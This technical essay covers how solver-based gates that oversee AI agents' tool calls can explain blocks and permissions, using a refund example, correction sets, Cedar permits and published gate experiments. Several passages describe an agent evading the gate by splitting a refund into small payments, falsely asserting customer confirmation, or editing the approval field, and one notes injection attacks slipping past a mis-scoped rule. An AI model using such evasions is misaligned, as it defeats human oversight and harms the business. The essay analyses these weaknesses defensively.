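In the refund example, a repair must remove either both ways of forcing the payment (*a*, and R3 with f4) or both ways of forbidding it (R1 with f1 and f2, and R2 with f3), because any remaining pair of one of each would still form a MUS. To stop the payment being forced, a repair can remove *a* and either R3 or f4, which gives two MCSes. To stop it being forbidden, a repair can remove one of R1, f1 or f2 and one of R2 or f3, which gives six more.

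| MCS | What the shop would have to do |
|---|---|
| {f2, f3} | Get approval and pay to the original card |
| {f1, f3} | Refund at most $200 and pay to the original card |
| {R1, f3} | Waive the approval rule and pay to the original card |
| {f2, R2} | Get approval and waive the destination rule |
| {f1, R2} | Refund at most $200 and waive the destination rule |
| {R1, R2} | Waive both rules |
| {a, R3} | Not pay, and waive the same-day rule |
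| {a, f4} | Not pay, and change the customer's gold status |

Every row shares a member with each of the four MUSes. For instance, {a, R3} shares *a* with {a, R1, f1, f2} and {a, R2, f3}, and it shares R3 with the two conflicts between the shop's own rules.

The number of repairs can be very different from the number of conflicts. Liffiton and Sakallah point out that n conflicts with k members each and no member in common have kⁿ MCSes, so ten unrelated conflicts of three constraints each allow 59,049 repairs. There can also be far fewer repairs than conflicts. The shop that keeps two records of each of ten conditions has 1,024 MUSes for one forbidden payment, but only twelve repairs, few enough for an overseer to read. The options are to drop the payment, waive the rule, or correct both records of any one condition.

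Liffiton and Sakallah's program CAMUS finds all the MCSes first and computes the MUSes from them, because satisfiable sets are usually easier to find than minimal unsatisfiable ones. It gives each constraint a switch and lets the solver turn off at most one constraint, then at most two, and so on. Whenever it finds an MCS, it adds a condition that at least one constraint in that MCS must stay on, so the solver can't return the same MCS again with unnecessary constraints added. On the refund, CAMUS would find nothing with one constraint off, all eight MCSes with two off, and nothing after that.

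### The smallest repair and the cheapest one

Every member of an MCS is necessary, but another MCS may have fewer members. Liffiton and Sakallah's running example amounts to six constraints: "p", "not p", "if p then q", "not q", "if p then r" and "not r". Removing "p" resolves every conflict, so "p" alone is an MCS. Basic Linear Search, checking the constraints in the order listed, keeps "p" and removes "not p", "not q" and "not r", which together form another MCS.

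Finding a smallest MCS is an optimization problem called maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. A MaxSAT solver looks for an assignment that satisfies all the hard constraints and as many soft ones as possible. The soft constraints that this assignment leaves unsatisfied form a smallest MCS. This takes more work than finding an MCS of any size. In *On Computing Minimal Correction Subsets*, Marques-Silva, Heras and colleagues distinguish methods that use a MaxSAT solver from methods that call an ordinary solver repeatedly. Grégoire and colleagues cite that group's finding that methods designed for MCSes can be faster than MaxSAT methods.

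All eight repairs for the refund have two members, so size doesn't help choose among them. A MaxSAT solver could return {R1, R2} just as well as {f2, f3}.

Weights can rank the possible repairs. In weighted MaxSAT, each soft constraint has a weight, and the solver minimizes the total weight of the constraints it gives up. Suppose the shop assigns 100 to each of R1, R2 and R4; 50 to each of f1, f4 and f5; 20 to R3; 5 to *a*; 2 to f2; and 1 to f3. The repair with the lowest total weight is then {f2, f3} with 3, followed by {*a*, R3} with 25.

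Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, outline an algorithm called MaxHS that uses the duality to find the cheapest repair without listing all the conflicts. It collects unsat cores and repeatedly removes the cheapest set of constraints that hits all the cores it has found so far. On the refund it might go like this:

1. All ten constraints are unsatisfiable, and the solver returns the core {a, R2, f3}. The cheapest way to hit it is f3, at a cost of 1.
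2. Without f3 the constraints are still unsatisfiable, and the solver returns {a, R1, f1, f2}. Removing *a* would hit both cores at a cost of 5, but {f2, f3} costs only 3.
3. Without f2 and f3 the constraints are satisfiable, so the search ends.

Nothing cheaper can exist, because every repair has to hit both of these cores and {f2, f3} is the cheapest set that does.

The result is only as good as the weights, and people may find it hard to put numbers on rules. If managers' time is scarce and the shop raises the weight of f2 from 2 to 30, {f2, f3} totals 31 while {a, R3} still totals 25. The solver now recommends breaking the promise to gold customers, which nobody intended when they changed the number. The weights are also added together, so a long enough list of harmless changes will have a higher total than waiving an important rule.

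*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) treats a hard constraint as one with infinite weight, and notes that a weight one greater than the total of the soft weights works in practice. If only *a*, f2 and f3 are soft and their weights add up to 8, giving every other constraint a weight of 9 protects it. This works as long as waiving soft constraints can resolve the conflict. When it can't, a solver with finite weights waives one of the protected constraints anyway. A solver with truly hard constraints instead reports that there is no solution, which is much better for a safety rule.

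### Who may change what

When a constraint is made hard, the list of eight repairs loses every repair that contains it and gains no new ones. So the choice of soft constraints determines what advice an overseer can get.

| Soft constraints | MCSes |
|---|---|
| a, f2, f3 | {f2, f3} |
| R1 to R4 | {R1, R2} |
| R1 to R4 and a | {R1, R2} and {a, R3} |
| a, f3 | None |
| f2 | None |

The top row suits a manager who can approve the refund, change its destination or stop it, but has no authority over the rules, the amount or the customer's status. The only repair is to get approval and pay the refund to the original card. Cancelling the refund would break R3, so *a* isn't part of the advice.

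If only the rules are soft, the same solver with the same facts recommends waiving both rules that protect the shop's money. That would be dangerous advice for someone approving payments. An engineer might still reasonably choose this setting, because facts can't be changed the way rules can, and an explanation in terms of rules is easy to show to a rule writer.

The last two rows describe a customer who can change only the destination or withdraw the request, and a manager who can only give approval. Neither can fix the problem alone. Reiter proves that, in general, a diagnosis exists only if the part that stays fixed is consistent. "No repair" is therefore a useful answer, because it shows the overseer that somebody else needs to be involved. A program that softened more constraints until it found a repair would hide that need.

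Whether *a* is hard or soft matters most in an ordinary breach. If the customer is not a gold customer, {a} is the smallest MCS, so a MaxSAT solver returns "don't pay", which the manager already knew from the block. To find out what would let the refund go through, the engineers have to make *a* hard, so that the solver selects from the six repairs that change or waive something else. In a deadlock, however, a soft *a* at least allows the solver to show that stopping the payment requires waiving R3 or changing the customer's status.

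### When a minimal repair is a bad idea

The size of a repair depends on how the engineers divided the policy into constraints. Suppose they had written R1 and R2 as one rule: "A refund must go to the original card, and above $200 it needs a manager's approval." Waiving that rule would end every conflict with a single change, while getting approval and changing the card would still take two. The combined rule would therefore be the only smallest MCS, and the solver would recommend waiving the whole policy, even though its content was the same.

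Other repairs are impossible or dishonest. The shop can't change the fact that the customer is owed $450, and it shouldn't revoke a customer's gold status to get out of an obligation. An agent that receives {f1, f3} as feedback could follow it in a way nobody wanted, by splitting the refund into three payments of $150 to the original card. Each payment would comply with R1, and no manager would see any of them.

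Hard constraints are the obvious way to avoid waiving a safety rule, and they are probably the right default for anyone who approves individual actions. But the real defect in the example may be R3, and no repair can include R3 while it is a hard constraint. The people who maintain the rules therefore need a separate run in which the rules are soft. They can read {a, R3} as a suggestion to amend R3, while a manager in a hurry might read it as permission to ignore the rule.

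A gate can also let a person choose among several repairs. It can confirm beforehand that each one would work, as Sankar and colleagues' gate does with the repairs it proves, but logic can't determine which one the shop should prefer. The comparison with Reiter's faulty circuits fails here because competing diagnoses are rival hypotheses about what is wrong, and Reiter recommends further measurements to tell them apart. All eight repairs of the refund would remove the conflict, so no measurement can show which one is right.

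Measurement is still useful if the records may be wrong. The f2 in {f2, f3} can mean "get approval", or "correct the record" if a manager has already approved the refund, so the manager should check which of the named facts are true before granting or refusing anything. A repair can also miss problems that depend on facts the gate doesn't have. If the original card has expired and the gate has no record of that, {f2, f3} removes every conflict the solver can find, but the payment still fails.

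### Repairs as feedback to a language model

*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) uses MCSes to help a language model correct its own answers. The model answers a question about a given text, and the system splits the answer into separate claims. A language model translates the text and the logical, mathematical and time-related claims into constraints for Z3, while a panel of language models judges the vague and commonsense claims. The constraints from the text are hard and the claims are soft, so the system can only advise giving up claims.

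If the claims are inconsistent, VERGE goes through them from highest to lowest confidence and, as in Basic Linear Search, adds each one to a set if the set stays satisfiable. The claims it leaves out form the MCS. VERGE then describes the conflict and the MCS to the model in a new prompt and instructs it to correct its derivation without weakening the premises. In the main experiments, VERGE did this at most three times per question.

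The sorted pass, which Singh and colleagues call an approximation, finds a true MCS, though it may not be the smallest. They justify the pass by comparing its 20 solver calls for 20 claims with the more than a million needed to try every subset. A MaxSAT solver doesn't try every subset either, so the actual saving is probably smaller.

One of their test questions concerns Alan, a party guest who likes fish. Every guest drinks wine or beer, guests who drink wine eat cheese, and nobody who eats cheese likes fish. The model first answered that Alan drinks wine. It then received feedback that this claim contradicts Alan's liking for fish and that deleting it would repair the conflict, and it correctly answered "beer". The suggested repair added little, since the answer contained only one claim to delete. Learning that the claim conflicted with Alan's liking for fish was probably more helpful.

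The ablation tests whether MCSes help in general. Singh and colleagues ran the system with and without them on six reasoning benchmarks and three models. These are the scores for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in percent:

| Benchmark | With MCS | Without MCS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic in ordinary language) | 84.7 | 80.7 | 4.0 |
| ProofWriter (synthetic deductions) | 89.9 | 88.7 | 1.2 |
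| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 91.0 | 88.9 | 2.1 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 91.7 | 83.0 | 8.7 |
| BBEH (mixed hard reasoning) | 58.9 | 54.1 | 4.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 30.5 | 21.0 | 9.5 |

The average gain is 5.1 points. Singh and colleagues also tested less detailed feedback on this model. The average score was 7.4 points below the full system's when the feedback contained only the unsat core, and 11.4 points below it when the feedback contained little more than the verdict. This supports the idea that a repair is more useful to a model than a conflict alone, but the AR-LSAT results are hard to reconcile with it. Verdict-only feedback reached 89.2% there, well above the 83.0% of the version without MCSes, although neither gave the model a repair. MCSes are therefore unlikely to account for the whole 8.7-point difference on that benchmark.

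The average gain was 7.8 points for the small GPT-OSS-20B, 5.1 for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.9 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet gained half a point, which is within the margin of error. Sonnet gained the least on average, but it wasn't the strongest model on that exam, where it scored 17.2% with the full system and GPT-OSS-120B scored 30.5%. All three models date from 2025, though, and a current model that makes fewer logical mistakes may gain even less.

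Singh and colleagues expect the opposite trend, arguing that repairs become useful only once a model can write valid code. Only about 30% of the solver code that GPT-OSS-20B wrote was syntactically valid, against more than 90% for the larger models. Yet GPT-OSS-20B gained the most from MCSes, perhaps because it had more errors to correct.

VERGE's feedback always goes to a language model, so none of these scores measure whether a repair helps a person. The model can also drop a claim from its draft without harming anyone. An agent that receives {f2, f3} from a gate can change the refund's destination in its next tool call, but it has to wait for a manager to approve the payment, and the manager needs some way to judge whether they should approve it.

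## How can it explain why an action was allowed?

Suppose the manager approves the $450 refund and the agent changes its destination to the original card. The rules and facts no longer conflict, so the solver returns "satisfiable" and the gate issues the refund. There is no MUS or MCS, because both exist only where constraints conflict. The solver also returns an assignment that satisfies all the constraints, but it includes a value for every variable, even those that made no difference. An auditor who wants to know why the refund was allowed would have to guess which values mattered.

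### Consistent with the rules, or entailed by them

A permission is consistent with the rules and facts if all of them can be true together. The rules and facts entail the permission if it is true whenever they are. To test entailment, a program adds "not permitted" to the rules and facts and checks that the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Testing both consistency and entailment gives four possible results. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a product of Amazon's cloud business that uses a solver to check a language model's answers against an organization's rules. The product has a label for each of the four results.

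| With "permitted" | With "not permitted" | The rules and facts ... | AWS's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | entail the permission | VALID |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | leave it open | SATISFIABLE |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | rule it out | INVALID |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | contradict each other | IMPOSSIBLE |

Winston and colleagues' gate runs only the first test, so it can't distinguish the first two rows. A gate like this therefore lets a large refund through when the approval record is missing, whereas one that requires entailment would stop it. For a result in the second row, AWS's product returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, and AWS recommends comparing them to find the missing condition. Here the scenarios would differ in *approved*, which is already a useful explanation.

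The second test isn't safe by itself either, because contradictory constraints entail everything. In the original deadlock, a gate that ran only this test would find that the rules and facts entail the payment.

Entailment also requires a statement of when the shop permits a payment, and R1 to R4 don't include one. R1, R2 and R4 restrict payments, and R3 requires some. The engineers have to add that whatever the rules don't forbid is permitted, which gives this formula, where ↔ means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or":

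permitted ↔ (amount ≤ 200 ∨ approved) ∧ destination = original card ∧ confirmed

The formula omits R3 because paying can't break a rule that requires payment. It no longer allows an action whose approval is unknown, but it can still allow one that breaks a prohibition nobody wrote down. For example, if the shop refuses refunds on orders older than 90 days but that rule was never recorded, the formula entails that refunding a two-year-old order is permitted. AWS similarly warns that its own product might return VALID for the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable captures whether the note is fake.

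Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how much harm such silent permissions can do. Their system compiles written policies into gates with two kinds of rule. A precondition blocks a call until its condition holds, so a missing fact blocks the call. A prohibition blocks a call only while its condition holds, so a missing fact lets the call through without warning. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

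One test used a simulated Slack workspace from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. A rule prohibiting unknown recipients was attached to a tool that had no "recipient" argument, so the rule could never apply, and attacks got through in 15 of 105 combinations of task and attack. After the compiler substituted a broader condition that fitted the tool, no attacks got through, but the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%. A log of only the rules that blocked something would have been empty for the 15 successful attacks, as it would be for a harmless call.

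### The facts that guarantee a permission

Let v be the values of the facts in a particular case, and let κ(x) be the gate's verdict when the facts have the values x. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives two definitions for learned classifiers that work equally well for a gate. A set X of facts is an abductive explanation of the verdict "allow" if

- κ(x) = allow for every x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, and
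- the first condition fails for X \ {t}, for every t in X.

A set Y of facts is a contrastive explanation if

- κ(x) ≠ allow for some x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and
- the first condition fails for Y \ {t}, for every t in Y.

The facts in an abductive explanation guarantee that the action is permitted, whatever the other facts are. Changing the facts in a contrastive explanation could lead to a different verdict.

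Existing algorithms can compute both abductive and contrastive explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the facts of a case contradict the negation of its verdict. If the gate's verdict is "allow", the facts, the rules and "the verdict is not allow" are unsatisfiable together. An engineer treats the rules and the negated verdict as hard constraints and the facts as soft ones. Every MUS is then a set of facts that rules out a block, which makes it an abductive explanation, and every MCS is a contrastive explanation. Each explanation of one kind is therefore a minimal hitting set of all those of the other kind.

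For the refund, the negated verdict amounts to the claim that at least one rule is broken:

(amount > 200 ∧ ¬approved) ∨ destination ≠ original card ∨ ¬confirmed

Deletion then takes five solver calls, one for each fact.

| Fact set free | Could the gate now block the refund? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is $450 | No, because approval covers any amount | Drop |
| A manager has approved | Yes, if there were no approval | Keep |
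| The refund goes to the original card | Yes, if it went to a gift card | Keep |
| The customer has confirmed | Yes, if they hadn't | Keep |
| The customer is a gold customer | No, because status doesn't affect permission | Drop |

The result, {approved, card, confirmed}, is the only abductive explanation, so testing the facts in another order would give the same result. Each of its three facts is also a contrastive explanation by itself.

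The explanation omits the amount because R1 doesn't limit how much a manager can approve. It therefore covers a refund of $45,000 as well as one of $450, which may alarm whoever wrote R1. The variable *approved* is only a yes or no, so a manager's approval of a $450 refund would still apply if the agent later raised the amount. If the engineers instead recorded the highest amount the manager approved, the explanation would include both that limit and the refund amount.

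A log of the gate's tests would probably include the amount, since the gate compares it with 200 to check whether R1 requires approval. Such a log can be much longer than necessary. In an example from Marques-Silva, a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions tests five squares on the path to one verdict, although two of them guarantee it. Some overseers may still prefer the log in the refund case, because the amount is why anyone asked for approval.

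If the refund is $150 and a manager has approved it anyway, the answers change:

| Case | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| $450, approved | {approved, card, confirmed} | {approved}, {card}, {confirmed} |
| $150, approved | {amount, card, confirmed} and {approved, card, confirmed} | {card}, {confirmed}, {amount, approved} |

Either the small amount or the approval is enough to satisfy R1, so both would have to change before R1 could block the refund. Deletion returns only one of the two abductive explanations, and which one depends on the order in which it tests the facts. An auditor who sees {approved, card, confirmed} could wrongly conclude that a $150 refund needs approval. The program can guard against this mistake by identifying the facts that appear in every abductive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that these are exactly the facts that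 form a contrastive explanation alone, so the program can find them with one solver call per fact, by freeing that fact and checking whether a block becomes possible.

An auditor can also use the contrastive explanations as a list of records to check. At $450, a single false record of the approval, the destination or the confirmation would make the payment wrong. At $150, a false approval record would matter only if the recorded amount was wrong too. Contrastive explanations also tend to be short. When Ignatiev and colleagues computed every explanation for classifiers trained on six datasets, the contrastive ones averaged between 1.4 and 3.6 facts, depending on the dataset, and the abductive ones were usually longer. But a decision can have many explanations of both kinds. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit records, the average decision had 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations.

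Some gates have more than two verdicts. Suppose the shop's gate refers a large refund to a manager when only the approval is missing, and blocks it when the destination is wrong or the customer hasn't confirmed. The answer to "Why did the gate allow the $450 refund rather than refer it?" is then {approved}, and the answers to "Why did the gate not block it?" are {card} and {confirmed}. Ignatiev and colleagues call these targeted contrastive explanations. To find one, a program requires the other verdict, frees all the facts, and then goes through them one at a time, putting each back if that verdict remains possible. The hitting-set relation doesn't hold for targeted explanations.

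### When some facts depend on others

Freeing a fact makes the solver consider every value it could have, including combinations that never occur. Suppose a manager can enter an approval only after the customer has confirmed. If the engineers add this as a hard constraint, {approved, card} guarantees the permission at $450, because the approval implies the confirmation. The confirmation then appears in no explanation, abductive or contrastive, even though R4 requires it. This is correct as long as the constraint is true, but if a software fault let managers approve refunds before the customer confirmed, the explanations would give the auditor no reason to check for the confirmation.

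Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that constraints can also produce unwanted explanations. Suppose the shop changes its software so that refunds to gold customers always go to the original card. Then {approved, gold, confirmed} also guarantees the permission. This explanation is logically correct, but it suggests that gold customers are treated more leniently, even though no rule about permission mentions their status.

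The number of such explanations can grow quickly. If the shop's system sets *approved* exactly when at least five of ten managers have signed, and all ten have, then any five signatures can replace *approved*. This adds 252 abductive explanations to the original one.

Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing coverage, the set of possible cases to which an explanation applies. Every case with a gold customer has the original card as its destination, but so do many other cases. The coverage of {approved, gold, confirmed} therefore lies strictly inside that of {approved, card, confirmed}, so the program discards the narrower explanation. It discards the 252 sets of signatures for the same reason. Comparing coverage makes the computation much harder in the worst case. Cooper and Amgoud also propose working from a sample of cases, which takes far less computation, but the explanations for different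 cases may then be inconsistent with each other.

### From one call to a course of action

An agent usually takes several steps to reach a payment. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, by Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, extends abductive explanations to a sequence of actions. For a trained neural network that chooses the next action in each situation, the paper looks for a minimal set of facts about the starting situation that guarantees the whole sequence.

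In one example, a driver called Yvette needs to use a toll road but has neither cash nor a pass. The recommended plan is to drive to a cash machine, withdraw money, drive to the toll gate, pay, and drive on. Removing "it is Friday" from the starting facts changes nothing, so the explanation leaves it out. Removing "it is sunny" doesn't change the first action, but the plan could change at the cash machine, because under the rules for choosing actions Yvette would buy a pass online on a rainy day. The explanation therefore has to include "it is sunny", and a reader may well question a plan that depends on the weather.

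Selvey and colleagues prove that such an explanation can be computed without putting every step into a single large formula. Their program takes a candidate set of facts, updates it with the known effects of each action, and checks at every step whether the updated set guarantees the next action. The candidate explains the sequence if and only if it passes every check. For n actions and m facts, this takes at most about n·m solver calls, and in their experiments it was 5 to 10 times faster than the single formula. The longest plan they explained in one domain had 41 actions and took 1,442 calls. Most explanations in that domain contained about a quarter of the starting facts.

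The method also works for a gate's verdicts. Suppose the $450 refund has approval and the customer's confirmation, but its destination is still the gift card. The agent changes the destination, which no rule restricts, and then pays. The explanation of the payment alone is {approved, card, confirmed}. The explanation of both steps, traced back to the start, is only {approved, confirmed}, because the first step sets the destination regardless of what it was before. The difference shows an overseer that the agent itself satisfied one of the three conditions. If the agent could also write to the approval field and did so, the explanation of the whole sequence would be {confirmed}, and the shop would know that its approval rule does not protect against the agent.

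However, the method requires a model of what every action does, and each action must have one fixed result. Asking a customer to confirm has no fixed result, because the customer may refuse. Selvey and colleagues suggest covering uncertain outcomes with a tree of possible sequences, but they leave this to future work. Dependencies among facts are a problem here too, because they may cause the step-by-step method to return a set that isn't minimal.

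### Naming the permit that applied

A gate can avoid much of this computation if its rules state what the agent may do. In Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed, every rule is either a permit or a forbid, and a request is allowed only if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a Cedar-based gate for agents' tool calls. When Cedar allows a request, it also returns the names of the permits that applied.

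The shop could write two permits:

- P1 permits a refund of at most $200 if it goes to the original card and the customer has confirmed.
- P2 permits a refund of any amount if a manager has approved it, it goes to the original card and the customer has confirmed.

For the approved $450 refund, Cedar would name P2, whose three conditions are exactly the abductive explanation. For the approved $150 refund, it would name both permits, one for each abductive explanation. This match depends on how the engineers write the permits. If they combined the permits into one with the condition "at most $200 or approved", Cedar would return the same name for both refunds, and the overseer couldn't tell which alternative had applied.

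A permit's name can also leave out part of the reason an action was allowed. In one of AWS's examples, a permit covers refunds under $500 and a forbid covers orders more than 90 days old. When the gate allows a $450 refund on a recent order, Cedar names only the permit, although the verdict depends equally on the order's date. An abductive explanation would include both the amount and the date. The omission is more serious when Cedar hits an error while evaluating a forbid, for example because the order date is missing. Cedar then skips that forbid and may allow the request, a behavior the designers chose so that one faulty rule couldn't block everything. It reports the error alongside the verdict, but an overseer who reads only the permit's name would miss it.

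Permits can also be too broad. AWS gives the example of a permit that allows a discount if the order contains at least 100 items, or fewer than 100 items, or comes from a platinum customer. Every order meets one of the first two conditions, so the abductive explanation of any discount the permit allows is the empty set, a clear sign that the permit places no limit on discounts. AWS's analysis tool detects such permits before deployment.

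Each of these verdicts concerns a single call, so P1 would still allow an agent to split the $450 refund into three payments of $150. InfoQ (2026) describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose conditions can refer to earlier tool calls, including their number and combined amount. Dogwood computes these values from the agent's history and passes them to Cedar as additional facts. If P1 also required the session's refunds to total at most $200, the gate would allow the first $150 payment and refuse the second. The explanation of the first payment would include the running total, but an overseer who doubted that figure would have to look up the individual payments.

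With permits, a forgotten rule usually leads to a wrong refusal, which customers are likely to report. But refusals become harder to explain. When no permit applies, Cedar's list of deciding rules is empty. The overseer would therefore learn that nothing permitted the original $450 refund to a gift card, but not that the approval was missing and the destination was wrong.

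## What do existing agent gates report when they block an action?

Most gates report something more useful than Cedar's empty list, but hardly any compute a MUS or an MCS. Gates also differ in who receives the report. An agent can use it to try another call within seconds, whereas a person may need it to approve a payment or amend a rule.

### An unsat core in the retry prompt

When Z3 finds a call unsatisfiable, Winston and colleagues' gate prompts the agent to revise its plan and includes an unsat core in the prompt. The agent gets up to three attempts before control returns to the user. Attempts are limited because no revision would help if the fault lies in the translated rules or the solver.

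Winston and colleagues call this core "minimum" but describe no step that minimizes it, so it may contain unneeded members. Even a minimal core would show the agent only one conflict at a time. After receiving {a, R2, f3}, the agent could change the refund's destination to the original card and then be blocked again because the approval is also missing. A report listing both conflicts would save the agent one of its three attempts.

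An agent could also use the core to get past the gate dishonestly. If the core shows that the customer's confirmation is missing, the agent could write that the customer has confirmed, and the language model that extracts the gate's facts from the conversation might record this as true. Sankar and colleagues' gate is much less exposed to this because it relies on the organization's records.

Winston and colleagues tested their gate on 50 airline tasks with 13 tools and a policy of 1,242 words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and each task ran four times. With the gate, the agent made fewer invalid changes to records but also fewer correct ones, and its overall success rate rose slightly. It also became more consistent. The chance of solving a task in all four runs was 26% lower than the chance of solving it in a single run, compared with 40% lower without the gate.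 However, Winston and colleagues didn't test a version that blocked calls without returning a core, so it's unclear from their results whether the explanation helped.

### A list of failed rules

When Sankar and colleagues' gate denies a call, it returns a decision record listing the rules the call failed, any errors in evaluating them, and the evidence the gate used. For the $450 refund, it would name both R1 and R2. Either rule alone would block the call, so the list isn't minimal, but when a call breaks the rules, the full list is more useful to the agent than a single MUS. The gate also adds a hint in ordinary language, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The formal policy determines the record, but nothing verifies the hint.

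Unlike Winston and colleagues, Sankar and colleagues compared this feedback with a bare denial, which only states that the call did not run. They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from *τ²-Bench*, running each model once per task under each condition.

| All five models | Bare denial | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
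| Denied actions that the agent later carried out properly | 34 | 48 |
| Denials after which the agent repeated the same call and failed again | 30% | 22% |
| Tasks solved | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions with feedback and 5.5% without it (p ≈ 0.02). The difference in solved tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and the models solved 72.7% of tasks without any gate. These results suggest that feedback changed what the agents did after a block, but it may not have helped them solve more tasks.

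Four of the five models solved 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more tasks with feedback than with a bare denial. The largest model's score fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. But in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare denials, the feedback can't have caused the failure, because the model received no denial in the feedback run. The agents and simulated customers behaved somewhat differently in every run, so the other models' gains are uncertain too.

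The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the formal record from that of the hint. An agent that reads "ask the customer to confirm the exchange" hardly needs the name of the failed rule, so the unverified hint may account for most of the effect.

Other gates from 2026 report failed rules in different forms. Yu and colleagues' NOMOS returns the rule's name and the exact policy sentence behind it. *Sapien* (2026) describes a gate that generates a policy from each user's request. Its denials include the argument that failed, the condition it failed and that condition's source code. The agent also sees the policy, although the gate may generate parts of it only during the run. A shop manager would probably much prefer NOMOS's policy sentence to source code, even though source code is precise.

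*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. In its example, the rules derive that an email is "tainted" and that it contains a secret, and the gate blocks the email. The software that attempted the action receives a denial trace or a feedback message. If the trace includes the derivation, a reader can see why the email counts as tainted, which they couldn't learn from the name of a failed rule.

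The gate in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) tests conditions in order, stops at the first one that doesn't pass, and records that condition's name and message in the audit log. For the refund, the log would contain only R1 or R2, whichever the gate tested first, and someone who fixed that problem would then run into the other one.

### A call that would pass

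Sankar and colleagues also wrote a search for corrected calls. It tries up to 32 edits of the call's arguments in order of preference and returns the first one that Lean can prove the policy allows. A separate condition rules out edits that would change what the user wanted. They ran the search on the 1,613 policy denials from their experiments, which they first sorted by what would fix them:

| What would fix the denied call | Denials |
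|---|---|
| Using one of the agent's own tools instead | 534 |
| Taking an earlier step first, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Changing the arguments | 252 |
| Getting the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the agent had already done it | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy doesn't allow it | 153 |

Only the 252 denials caused by arguments were candidates for repair. The search repaired 88 of them, with a median time of 2 milliseconds per denial. In 64 cases, the repair redirected a refund to the order's original payment method, the same change as giving up f3 in the refund example. Another 18 repairs changed the payment method for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card.

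In the refund example, changing the destination wouldn't be enough, because the approval would still be missing. Reducing the amount to $200 as well would satisfy the rules, but a sensible condition on edits would reject that, since the customer is owed $450. The search would then return nothing, though a repair might still exist outside its list of edits. When an MCS computation finds no repair, that proves none exists among the changes it is allowed to make.

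The search ran after the experiments, so no agent received a proved repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call without help, and it solved 16 of those tasks, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs were sensible, but an agent that finds the right call by itself is probably doing better on the task anyway.

*MENTOR* (2026) describes a gate that gives such advice while the agent is working. It checks a call's arguments with SMT constraints and the order of calls with temporal logic, which can express what must happen before or after something else. When it blocks a call, it returns either repaired arguments or another call that the agent must make first. It also treats ending the task as a call, which it blocks while the task is incomplete.

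Such a gate could enforce a duty like R3, which a gate that checks only proposed payments can't do. If the shop required the same-day refund before the task ends, the gate would stop the agent from finishing without paying. In the deadlock, however, the gate would block both the payment and the end of the task, so the agent would be stuck unless it had a tool for requesting a manager's approval.

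Retrying doesn't help when the error lies outside the agent's plan. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that tells the model why a call was rejected, and the model then tries again. But if a tool runs and its result is wrong, for example because a reservation is still active after a cancellation, the whole system halts and an engineer has to correct the formal description of the tool.

### What Amazon's checks and Cedar return

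AWS's *Prove It, Part 2* describes two AWS systems, one for what an AI states and one for what it does. Automated Reasoning checks, the system for statements, test them against a policy and return findings labeled VALID, SATISFIABLE, INVALID or IMPOSSIBLE. The checks don't block anything, and the application determines what happens after a finding. An agent can also call the checks as a tool and correct its conclusions before it acts.

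AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* lists what the findings contain and recommends a response to each:

| Finding | What it contains | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules that support the answer | Send the answer and log the finding |
| INVALID | The rules that contradict it | Have the model rewrite the answer |
| SATISFIABLE | One scenario where the answer is true and one where it is false | Have the model add the missing conditions, or ask the user |
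| IMPOSSIBLE | The rules behind the contradiction | Ask the user to clarify |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Competing translations and a scenario that separates them | Ask the user to clarify |

Two further findings cover text that is too complex to check and text that is unrelated to the policy. Findings also list the parts of the text that the system couldn't translate, and a VALID result doesn't apply to those parts.

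The solver supplies the rules in a finding. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, state that these rules are sufficient for an independent check of the result, but don't claim that the set is minimal. In one of their examples, an airline's formalized policy contained one rule that denies a refund if the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel, and another that grants a refund to passengers who were denied boarding. For a passenger in both situations, the system returned IMPOSSIBLE along with these two rules. This set is minimal, because removing either rule would end the contradiction. The finding helped the people revising the policy, who had to add an exception that appeared elsewhere in the airline's document.

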